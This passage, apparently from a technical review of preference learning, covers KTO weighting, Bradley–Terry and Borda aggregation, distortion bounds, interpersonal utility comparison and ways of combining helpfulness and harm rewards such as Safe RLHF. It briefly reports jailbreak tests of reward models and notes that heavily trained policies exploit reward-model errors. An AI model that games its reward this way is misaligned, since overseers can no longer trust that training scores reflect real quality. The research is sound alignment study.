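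λ_U looks like the place to put a penalty. If λ_U is 2 and λ_D is 1, a bad example pushes twice as hard as a good one in the same position on the curve. But by default both weights are 1, and when the numbers of examples differ, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping

(λ_D × number of desirable examples) / (λ_U × number of undesirable examples)

between 1 and 1.5. *SLIME* (2026), which reviews the method, also presents the weights as a way to handle unbalanced data.

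Under this rule, the weight on an undesirable example depends on how many of them the developers collected. With 1,000 desirable and 100 undesirable examples, the weight on undesirable examples (λ_U) should be 6.7 to 10 times the weight on desirable ones (λ_D). If the developers then collect 900 more undesirable examples, λ_U should fall to between 0.67 and 1 times λ_D, even though nobody's opinion of how bad those answers are has changed.

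The recommended range, which came from trying different settings, gives desirable examples at least as much total weight as undesirable ones, the opposite of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this is because most benchmarks depend more on producing good answers than on avoiding bad ones, and say that undesirable examples might need more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output. The effect of the weighting also depends on the benchmark. In one experiment with equal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, halving λ_D, the weight on desirable examples, from 1 to 0.5 lowered the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 30.5%, but raised the score on a coding test from 30.9% to 32.2%.

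A single λ_U also gives a clumsy sentence the same weight as instructions for making a poison if both are labelled "undesirable". Developers who have ratings could give extreme examples more weight, as Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest, but they would still need to know how much more.

KTO does have an advantage over DPO when labels are inconsistent. Suppose 60% of comparisons favour answer A and 40% favour B. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a model trained with DPO can still produce B more often if the starting model favours B strongly enough. With β at 0.1, B would have to start out more than about 58 times as likely as A, which isn't unusual for whole paragraphs of text. KTO with equal weights always moves the balance towards A.

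Examples far from the reference point in either direction also have little effect on training, because σ is nearly flat there. This helps when a label is wrong, but when the label is right, an undesirable answer that the policy has become much more likely to give gets very little correction.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Raters may look inconsistent because the learner has the wrong idea of what they are judging. Reward learning for robots usually assumes that people compare two short clips of behaviour by the sum of the rewards in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare the clips by regret, which is how much worse the behaviour was than the best available. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is:

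value of the starting situation − (rewards during the clip + value of the final situation)

The value of a situation is the total reward that the best policy would collect from there.

In one of their examples, the first clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall. In the second, a car that was heading for a crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −1 for a scrape, −50 for a crash and 0 for everything else. The first clip has a total reward of 0, because the crash hasn't happened yet, and the second has −1. But the first car could have got 0 from where it started, and by the end of the clip the best it can get is −50, so its regret is 50. The second car did as well as it could, so its regret is 0.

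Most people would presumably prefer the second clip. A learner built on the assumption that people add up rewards must either treat that preference as a mistake or assign a positive reward to scraping a wall.

Knox and colleagues tested this with a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Participants learned that reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50 and each step cost $1 or $2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who didn't seem to understand the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

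Regret predicted these choices better than summed reward did. The average loss, for which lower is better, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice people actually made, so regret still left most of the uncertainty in place. When the researchers learned reward functions from small parts of the data, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often, but with larger parts both models always did.

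The participants knew the true rewards and the game was simple, so they could often recognise a bad move. Raters who can't tell whether a decision was good would fit the regret model less well. For chatbots, the two models make the same predictions when raters compare complete answers to the same prompt and nothing happens afterwards. Their predictions differ when raters judge unfinished work, such as the first ten minutes of an attempt to repair a database.

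### Values with no common measure

Even a better model of choice assumes that a trade-off rate exists, which philosophers who think some values are incomparable would deny. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz calls options that can't be compared incommensurable, and he tests for this by slightly improving one of them. Someone might judge that a career as a lawyer is neither better nor worse than one as a clarinettist. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make the legal career better, but many people still wouldn't judge it so.

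Ruth Chang accepts that such options aren't better, worse or equal, but argues that they can still be compared, and calls them "on a par". She points out that extreme cases are easy to compare. Mozart was a better artist than a hopeless sculptor, even if nobody can rank Mozart against Michelangelo, so creative achievement in music and in sculpture can't be wholly incomparable. On Chang's view, some trade-offs between two values have right answers, though no single rate converts one into the other.

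One reply to incommensurability is that people and institutions make these choices all the time. Transport departments put a monetary value on preventing a death, hospitals decide which operations to fund, and an assistant has to either answer a request or decline it. Anyone who spends $10 million on improving a junction to save one life treats that life as worth at least $10 million, even if they say that lives and money can't be compared.

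But people who have to choose between options they can't rank may just pick one, and may pick another the next day without having changed their minds. Treating such choices as measurements produces an exchange rate that the rater never had. Suppose raters compare three answers about a serious illness: a blunt and complete one, the same answer with a typo corrected, and a gentler one that leaves something out. They choose the corrected answer over the uncorrected one 95% of the time, but split evenly between the gentle answer and either of the blunt ones. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives the corrected answer a score of about 0.66, the gentle answer 0 and the uncorrected answer −0.66. This places the gentle answer above the uncorrected one by half the value of fixing the typo, a trade-off that none of the raters believes in.

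The same choices could come from raters who have a rate but find it hard to apply. If comparing bluntness with gentleness is 20 times as noisy as spotting a typo, correcting the typo would move an even split only to about 54%, which is hard to distinguish from no change. Choice data alone can't show whether Raz is right about a particular pair of values.

Developers may have to adopt a rate even where people don't have one, because their system still has to do something. Asking people might yield only a range. A rater might be sure that 100 useful answers justify one harmful answer of some minor kind, sure that five don't, and undecided about anything in between. Any rate between 5 and 100 would fit that rater's views. Similarly, a transport department might use one value of a life for every road partly to avoid spending ten times as much to save a life in one town as in the next. It can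 have that reason without believing that people already had the number in mind.

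## Comparing strength of preference between people

Even if every rater had a settled exchange rate, a reward model would still have to combine the rates of raters who disagree. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1 unit of utility for 60% of users and worse by 10 units for the other 40%. On average, A is worse by 3.4 units (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4). But if everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives A a reward about 0.41 higher than B's, which is ln(60/40), so training makes A more likely. The difference in reward would be the same if A were worse by 1,000 units for the 40%.

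This result would be less extreme if each person's choices were noisy in the way Bradley–Terry assumes. With one unit of utility equal to one unit of log-odds, the 60% would pick A only 73% of the time and the 40% would almost never pick it. A would win 44% of the comparisons, so the reward model would rightly put B ahead, though by 0.25 instead of 3.4. A slightly larger majority would be enough to put A ahead. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of users gain 1 unit. Their noisy choices alone give A 51% of the comparisons, however much the other 30% lose.

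### Differences the reward model can't see

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's income or the instructions they were following. Its example is a hypothetical company that trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' choices. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This saves most users a little reading, but some low-income students never find out how they could afford college.

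They prove that when raters differ in hidden ways, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, which here means the average probability that a rater prefers the answer to another one. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from a pool of answers, and a separate score for each answer. The proof is short:

1. The best fit makes each answer's predicted win rate equal its actual win rate, as it did for raters with cyclic preferences.
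2. Under the formula, an answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against the pool.
3. The scores therefore put the answers in the same order as their actual win rates.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the first step to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who found it before Bradley and Terry did.

Averaging an answer's percentile in each person's ranking also gives its Borda count. How much a person dislikes the answer therefore matters only through how many other answers they rank above it. If a person's utilities follow a bell curve, percentiles barely change at the extremes, so a disastrous answer counts as only slightly worse than a bad one. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this could be good or bad, because a system that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

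Borda count gives the same ranking as average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. This assumption is plausible for careless mistakes and small differences in taste, but not for an answer that matters enormously to a few people. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if raters always pick what they prefer, no algorithm given only their comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. In the opening case, the 40% would make the same choices if they lost 0.1 units instead of 10, but then A would be better on average.

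The ranking also depends on which answers are in the pool. Suppose the pool in the opening case also contains a copy of B with a typo, which everyone likes slightly less than B. A wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the other two. B wins 40% against A and 100% against its copy, for an average of 70%, so it now ranks above A even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. Language models produce many such near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though developers then have to decide what counts as close.

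Many developers also reduce several raters' labels to a majority vote before training, as Halpern and colleagues note. In the opening case, that would turn 60% support for A into unanimous support.

### Learning a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model output a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and predicts that a rater will prefer A to B with probability

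Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Another version learns a probability for each of several fixed scores. A wide distribution indicates that raters judge the answer differently, and it stays wide however much data the developers collect.

The test used a dataset that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels, without marking for the model which was which. In the bell-curve version, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness labels alone and 77% when it was trained on harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% when it was trained on both, a drop that reveals the hidden mixture.

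They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, a reward model scored one safe answer and one harmful one. The distributional model in the table is the version with fixed scores.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
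| Ordinary, harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, judged by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, judged by the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model did worse than the ordinary one until the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its distribution. The improvement therefore came from caution about answers with conflicting labels. The developer has to choose how cautious to be, which is another exchange rate.

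A spread also doesn't measure how much anyone loses. Given the 60–40 split in the opening case, the bell-curve version would estimate A's lead at about a quarter of the combined spread, whether the minority loses 10 units or 1,000. Developers could use the spread to find answers that divide people and then ask those people what is at stake.

### How much average utility training can lose

If no method always finds the answer with the highest average utility, it helps to know how far short a method can fall. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the policy it trains. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best average utility, while one with a distortion of 5 can leave a population with only a fifth of it.

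Gölz and colleagues assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference between that user's utilities for the two answers multiplied by a number k. This number is the same for everyone and measures how reliably choices follow utilities. (They call it β, but earlier sections use β for the strength of the penalty for drift.) At k = 10, a user picks an answer that is better by 0.1 about 73% of the time, and almost always picks the better answer when the difference is 1.

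If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is about k/2 when k is large. The following population shows why, with k = 10. For 4.8% of users, one special answer has a utility of 1 and every other answer has a utility of 0. For everyone else, the special answer has a utility of 0 and the others 0.01. The minority nearly always picks the special answer, while the majority picks it 47.5% of the time, so it wins exactly half of its comparisons. All the other comparisons are even too. The special answer's average utility is five times that of any other, but nothing in the data distinguishes it. With a large number of answers, an algorithm would have to be very lucky to find it.

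The table gives the bounds for large k and unlimited comparisons.

| Method | No limit on drift from the starting model | Limit on drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF and DPO | between about k and k²/4 | can grow exponentially with k, or without bound |
| Nash learning | about k/2 | about k/2 |
| Best possible guarantee | about k/2 | about k/2 |

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other allowed policy, rather than giving each answer a score. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, the policy gives each answer a third of the time. Such a policy at least ties with the one that maximises average utility, and Gölz and colleagues use this to derive a limit on how much worse its average utility can be. The limit is the steepest slope of the choice curve divided by its average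 slope between differences of 0 and 1. For k = 10, the slopes are 2.5 and 0.5, so the limit is 5.

RLHF can do much worse when the answers that raters compare differ from those the policy can write. In Gölz and colleagues' example, nearly all comparisons involve one answer that the starting model almost never writes. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks the other two answers in the wrong order, and the policy has to choose between those two because it can't drift far from the starting model.

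*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the first, concludes that this mismatch causes the exponential growth. If raters compare answers drawn from the starting model itself, RLHF with capped rewards has a distortion proportional to k, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. This is a substantial correction in RLHF's favour, and it gives developers a reason to collect comparisons of their own model's answers instead of reusing comparisons of another model's.

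Distortion measures how a method performs on the worst-case population, so a method with a better bound isn't better for every population. For example, Nash learning makes the same mistake as RLHF in the opening case, because when there are only two answers it picks the one that wins more comparisons.

Asking each rater for a second comparison helps more than the bounds for one comparison suggest. An even split can mean that everyone is indifferent or that two camps feel strongly, and one comparison per rater doesn't show which. With two comparisons, a rater's first choice predicts the second if there are camps but not if everyone is indifferent. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences.

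Users don't always need to get the same answer. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) trained a policy that is given the groups a user belongs to, for example from account settings, and achieved the k/2 guarantee for every group at once, even if groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. A model trained this way could tell low-income students about the Pell Grant without bothering anyone else. The method can't settle conflicts in which the answer given to one user harms another person, as instructions for making a poison might.

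### Giving more weight to confident users

Aouad and colleagues find that ordinary training gives too little weight to users with strong preferences. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that the differences between compared answers follow a bell curve. Ordinary training then produces a weighted average of users' preferences, weighting each user by the average variance of their choices. A user who picks one answer 60% of the time has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while one who picks it 99% of the time has a variance of about 0.01. The second user's preference is 11 times as strong in log-odds but gets about one twenty-fourth of the weight.

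The sign estimator instead trains the reward model only to rank the more popular answer higher in as many comparisons as possible. The size of the majority no longer affects the target. This works if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, so that for every person who likes an answer more than average by some amount, another likes it less than average by the same amount. Two answers with equal average utility then split raters evenly, and when the averages differ, most raters prefer the answer with the higher average.

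The opening case breaks this assumption. The average difference between A and B is −3.4, with 60% of users 4.4 above that average and 40% 6.6 below it. The sign estimator therefore picks A as well. The estimator corrects for strong feelings on both sides of a question, but not for severe harm to a minority.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator by having GPT-4o-mini imitate 200 people based on their survey responses and state how likely each would be to prefer one answer over another. Ordinary training ranked about 12% of 43,834 pairs differently from the population's average utility, and the sign estimator about 8%. The symmetry assumption didn't hold exactly in this data, so the method can tolerate some violations. But the researchers inferred the utilities in this benchmark from how consistently each simulated person chose, which assumes that two equally consistent people care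 equally.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

When every answer has its own score, Borda count always ranks one answer above another if everyone prefers it. Real reward models score answers by shared features, so this guarantee can fail.

Suppose 60% of raters like jokes, 40% dislike them, and everyone slightly prefers correct spelling. A reward model adds up points for jokes and for spelling. Raters compare two kinds of pairs:

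- One answer has one more joke, and 60% choose it, so a joke should be worth 0.41.
- One answer has two more jokes and one fewer spelling mistake, and 60% choose it, because jokes matter more than spelling to both groups. Two jokes and a correction should therefore be worth 0.41 together.

The only values that fit both are 0.41 for a joke and −0.41 for correcting a mistake. The reward model therefore rewards spelling mistakes, even though nobody likes them. If about one comparison in 200 is between answers that differ only in spelling, and everyone picks the correct one, the value of a correction rises only to about −0.29.

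*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) calls this setting linear social choice because rewards are linear in an answer's features. It proves that the Bradley–Terry model and a broad family of generalisations can violate unanimity here, ranking one answer above another that everyone prefers. These methods can also fail to return a ranking that agrees with every majority vote, even when one is available. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm with fewer such violations than Bradley–Terry.

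Linear utilities also make it possible to limit distortion however many possible answers there are. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) shows that with d features, the best randomised voting rule has a distortion proportional to √d. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik assume that each person's weights on the features add up to 1, which they interpret as giving everyone equal influence. Without a constraint like this, distortion could be infinite, because a single voter with an enormous utility could outweigh all the others.

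### Whether utilities can be compared at all

Every benchmark in this section averages utilities across people. This requires an interpersonal comparison, which is a judgement about whether one person's gain is larger than another person's loss. A person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities don't provide this comparison, because multiplying them all by 10 leaves the preferences they represent unchanged but makes that person count ten times as much in the average.

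The economist Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that no observation could settle whether one person's preference is stronger than another's. A person's choices show the order of their preferences, and people can introspect only on their own minds. Robbins accepted that people make these comparisons in everyday life and that policy depends on them, but he regarded them as value judgements, not scientific findings.

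His argument is more convincing against exact ratios than against rough comparisons. There is good evidence that losing a chance to go to college is worse for one student than reading an unwanted paragraph is for another, even if nobody can say whether it is 500 or 5,000 times as bad.

John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, published in 1955, gives the best-known reason to add utilities up. It assumes that each person, and an observer who judges for society, has preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the observer is indifferent whenever everyone else is. It follows that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant:

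1. If two lotteries give every person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the observer is too. The observer's utility therefore depends only on the individuals' utilities.
2. For a coin flip between two lotteries, each individual's utility is the average of its values for the two lotteries, and so is the observer's.
3. The rule that converts individual utilities into the observer's utility must therefore turn averages into averages, which makes it linear.

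If the observer also sides with anyone who has a preference when nobody else objects, all the weights are positive. But the theorem doesn't determine their sizes. In the opening case, B wins by 3.4 with equal weights. If each gainer counts ten times as much as each loser, A wins by 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. An observer using either set of weights satisfies Harsanyi's conditions.

Harsanyi proposed imagining an equal chance of being anyone in the society, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. This justifies equal weights once the utilities are in a common unit. But choosing from that position requires judging whether being a low-income student without a grant is worse than being a high-income student with an extra paragraph to read, so the proposal doesn't supply the missing comparison between people.

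### Putting everyone on one scale

Developers who want to avoid making such comparisons one by one can adopt a rule that puts everyone's utilities on a common scale. Suppose two people have these utilities for four answers:

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 |

Equal-range normalisation makes the distance between each person's best and worst answer the same. Here both distances are already 1, so the utilities can be added as they are. Equal-variance normalisation divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 for person 1 and 0.39 for person 2. Borda count gives a point for each other answer that a person ranks below this one and half a point for a tie. The totals are:

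| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal ranges | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Equal standard deviations | 2.00 | 2.29 | 3.27 | 2.54 |
| Borda count | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Scaling both people's ratings to equal ranges ranks A above B, scaling them to equal standard deviations ranks B above A, and Borda count ties them, although their preferences are the same in all three cases. Person 1 rates every answer at one extreme or the other and so has the larger standard deviation. Dividing each person's ratings by their standard deviation therefore gives person 2 about 27% more weight.

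Equal ranges treat the gap between the best and worst answer as equally important to everyone. That seems fair in a vote, but it gives the same weight to a user whose answers differ only in punctuation and a user whose answers differ in the dose of a medicine. Equal variance has a similar weakness, since it treats everyone as caring equally about the answers as a whole. Developers make the same assumption when they divide each rater's stated payments by that rater's standard deviation. This can be a reasonable way to stop one rater who names huge sums from dominating the data, but it also removes any real difference in how much the raters care.

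Both rules let other answers affect the comparison between A and B. Without C, the standard deviations become 0.47 and 0.45, and equal variance favours A by 2.12 to 2.00. Without D, person 2's utilities run only from 0 to 0.9, so stretching them to a range of 1 makes A and B tie. For a language model, the weight a person gets can therefore depend on which answers the model happened to sample.

A better formula wouldn't avoid this. Amartya Sen proved in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting still holds when each person's utilities are cardinal but can't be compared with anyone else's. With three or more options, any rule that ranks them for every possible set of utilities and respects unanimous preferences must either let other options affect the ranking of a pair or make one person a dictator.

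Measuring preferences in money keeps the comparison between A and B independent of C and D, but it assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. If a unit of utility is worth $20 to person 1 and $100 to person 2, then A is worth $20 to person 1 and B is worth $90 to person 2. If person 1 is richer and the amounts are reversed, A is worth $100 and B $18. Gölz and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues instead use choice noise as the common unit, which assumes that people who care equally are equally consistent. As a result, a distracted rater counts for less than a careful one who cares just as much about the answer.

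Sen suggested partial comparability, which means accepting a range of possible weights and drawing only the conclusions that hold for every weight in that range. He used the example of Nero burning Rome. Someone who refuses all interpersonal comparisons can't say that the Romans lost more than Nero gained, but almost any plausible range of weights supports that conclusion.

In the opening case, B is better on average as long as a unit of loss to the minority counts for more than 15% of a unit of gain to the majority. A developer could be confident that it does without knowing the exact figure. Among the four answers, C has the highest total if a unit for person 2 counts for up to twice as much as a unit for person 1. The choice between A and B is much more sensitive to the weights, because it changes when person 2's unit counts for about 11% more than person 1's. If only A and B were available,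 a developer who accepted weights on both sides of that point would need another basis for choosing.

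## Combining separate scores by weights or limits

Averaging utilities across people requires a weight for each person. Developers have a similar problem within a single answer when one model scores its helpfulness and another scores its harm. The simplest way to combine the two is a weighted sum:

reward = helpfulness − w × harm

The weight w sets how many units of helpfulness offset one unit of harm. Whether a weight of 5 is strict depends on the units of both scores. When separately trained models produce the scores, the units depend on how consistently raters chose between responses, so the same weight can be strict with one harm model and lenient with another. A weight has a clear meaning only if the developers can say what one unit of each score stands for, such as an hour saved or an injury.

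### Compromises that no weight selects

A weighted sum has another limitation that better units don't fix. Suppose a user asks about combining two medicines, and the assistant can give one of three answers:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete, with risky details | 10 | 0 |
| Partial | 4 | 4 |
| Refusal | 0 | 10 |

The partial answer is an efficient compromise, because switching to either of the other answers improves one score only by lowering the other. But it never has the highest weighted sum. If helpfulness gets weight w and safety gets 1 − w, the complete answer scores 10w, the refusal 10(1 − w) and the partial answer 4. At least one of the weights is always 0.5 or more, so either the complete answer or the refusal always scores at least 5.

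Whether this is a fault depends on whether only averages matter. An assistant that flips a coin between the complete answer and the refusal averages 5 on both scores, which beats the partial answer. But each user gets either the risky details or no help at all, and many people would prefer an assistant that always gives the partial answer.

### Points set by experts

Experts can assign points directly, so that a developer doesn't have to weight scores from two models. For OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians wrote a rubric for each of 5,000 health conversations, listing criteria worth between −10 and +10 points each. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe the scoring in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, where they use it to test their own company's medical assistant. An answer's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, including the negative ones, divided by the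 total positive points available. Scores below 0 count as 0.

In one conversation, a patient with haemophilia is bleeding into a joint and their blood pressure is falling. The rubric has four criteria:

- tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences (+10)
- fails to tell the user to call for emergency help (−10)
- mentions giving fluids (+7)
- gives a specific dose of clotting factor (+8)

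The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never told the user to call for help. Its total was 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, which becomes 0. If it had also given the dose, it would have scored 5/25, or 0.2. A reply that only told the user to call for help, and did so in its last sentence, would have scored 0. The rubric therefore ranks detailed treatment advice with no call for help above a late call for help with no treatment advice. A developer can ask physicians whether they agree with that ranking, which is much harder to do with a weight between two learned scores.

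The division and the cut-off at 0 both change the exchange rates that the physicians wrote. A penalty of 10 points lowers the score by 0.4 here, but it would lower it by 1.0 in a conversation with only 10 positive points. How much a mistake lowers the score therefore depends on how many positive points the physicians assigned. If a developer used these scores as rewards in training, a second dangerous mistake would not lower the reward for an answer already at 0.

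The 10-point limit also means that a single penalty can count for at most twice as much as a criterion worth 5, even if the mistake could kill the patient. In the haemophilia rubric, the physicians partly got around this by covering the call for help in two criteria, so that an early call scores 20 points more than no call.

### Flattening the gains

A weighted sum values every unit of helpfulness equally, even when an answer is already very helpful. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, instead replace each reward r with

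u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt, and σ is the S-shaped curve of the Bradley–Terry model. They then add up the transformed scores. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Call an answer "good" in some respect if a rater would prefer it to the reference answer in that respect. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this has probability σ(r − r_ref).
2. Assume that, for a given prompt and answer, whether a rater judges the answer helpful enough is independent of whether they judge it harmless enough. The probability that it is good in both respects is then the product of the two probabilities.
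3. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding the transformed scores ranks answers by their probability of being good on every count.

In one example, one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, and another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. The raw rewards add up to about 4.4 for both answers. But the first has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both properties, and the second has about a 45% chance, so the transformed sum is higher for the first, more balanced answer.

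The transformation also selects the partial answer about medicines. With a reference of 3 for both helpfulness and safety, the partial answer gets −0.63 and each of the other two gets −3.05. A coin flip between those two also averages −3.05, so it no longer beats the partial answer.

The reference answer is essential because each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant. The constant is harmless in a plain sum, but it would change where an answer falls on the log-sigmoid curve. Subtracting the reference answer's score removes it. When Wang and colleagues applied the log-sigmoid without a reference, helpfulness training went worse than with raw rewards.

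The exchange rate between the scores is no longer fixed, because the slope of the curve falls from close to 1 far below the reference to close to 0 far above it. If an answer is 2 points below the reference on harmlessness and 2 points above it on helpfulness, a small gain in harmlessness is worth about 7.4 times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. If the answer is level with both references, the two gains are worth the same.

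The sum can still favour a harmful answer over a refusal. Suppose an answer is 4 points below the reference on harmlessness and 5 above it on helpfulness, for a total of about −4.0. A refusal that matches the reference on harmlessness but is 6 points below it on helpfulness gets about −6.7, so training would favour the harmful answer.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless. They compared it with a weighted sum of the raw rewards, trying helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and keeping the best. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in the training, scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often no matter how far the policy had drifted from the starting model. The gap was widest after a lot of drift, when the policy trained on raw rewards had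 begun to exploit errors in the reward models. But the test counted answers that were good on both properties, which is what the transformation was designed to produce, and the larger reward model learned from the same preference data as the smaller ones.

With this method, researchers still have to decide how much each score counts, but they do so by choosing the references instead of a weight. A lower reference for helpfulness is easier to exceed, so gains in helpfulness flatten out sooner and training concentrates on harmlessness. In the reinforcement learning experiment, the best weight on helpfulness in the ordinary sum was 0.6, so the researchers set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile of the starting model's answers instead of the median.

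### A steeper penalty below the threshold

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow a curve from economics, where it describes how people value each extra unit of a good less than the last. Their version has a threshold τ, which marks a satisfactory score, and two rules:

- above the threshold, the transformed reward is ((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or ln(r − τ + 1) when γ is 1
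- at or below the threshold, it is β(r − τ)

A larger γ makes gains above the threshold flatten out faster, and a larger β increases the penalty for shortfalls. This β is unrelated to the penalty for drift. The researchers tried several settings and chose β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0. The table compares this curve with the log-sigmoid.

| Score relative to the threshold or reference | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
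| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-sigmoid | −4.02 | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| Economic curve (β = 2, γ = 1) | −8 | −4 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.61 |

The log-sigmoid penalty is at most 1 point for each point of shortfall, while the developer sets the penalty in the economic curve. A loss just below the threshold counts twice as much as an equal gain just above it, much like loss aversion.

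They applied the curve to harmlessness only and trained Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. An automated judge rated its answers less harmful than those of a model trained on the plain sum in 75% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and more helpful in 52%. Harmlessness improved without a measurable loss of helpfulness. Simply doubling the weight on harmlessness might have produced some of the same gain, because the plain sum gave both scores a weight of 1 while the curve doubled the penalty for low harmlessness scores. Wang and colleagues' comparison is more convincing on this point because they tried nine weights.

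Without a reference answer for each prompt, a threshold of 0 could also be strict on one prompt and lenient on another, although it worked in this experiment.

### Limits instead of weights

Developers can also limit harm and make the assistant as helpful as possible within the limit. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, a 2025 dissertation, Agnihotri (2025) trains language models this way, maximising one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. The best-known example is Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, built in four steps:

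1. Raters label each answer safe or unsafe. An answer is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm.
2. Raters compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. The developers train a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels.
4. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

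Raters seem to have found the separate questions easier. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time about helpfulness and 66.5% about safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

The safety labels give the cost model a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone can't do. Dai and colleagues imagine an answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe and give it a cost of 0. They treat each label as a comparison with this answer, counting unsafe answers as more harmful and safe ones as less harmful. The model gives an answer with cost C a probability σ(C) of being unsafe, which is one half when C is 0.

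Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of 0 or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so they limited the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first of three rounds of training and −3 in the other two.

To enforce the limit, training maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a price on cost that changes during training. After each update of the policy, the algorithm adjusts λ by the rule

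ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α × λ_old × (average cost − limit)

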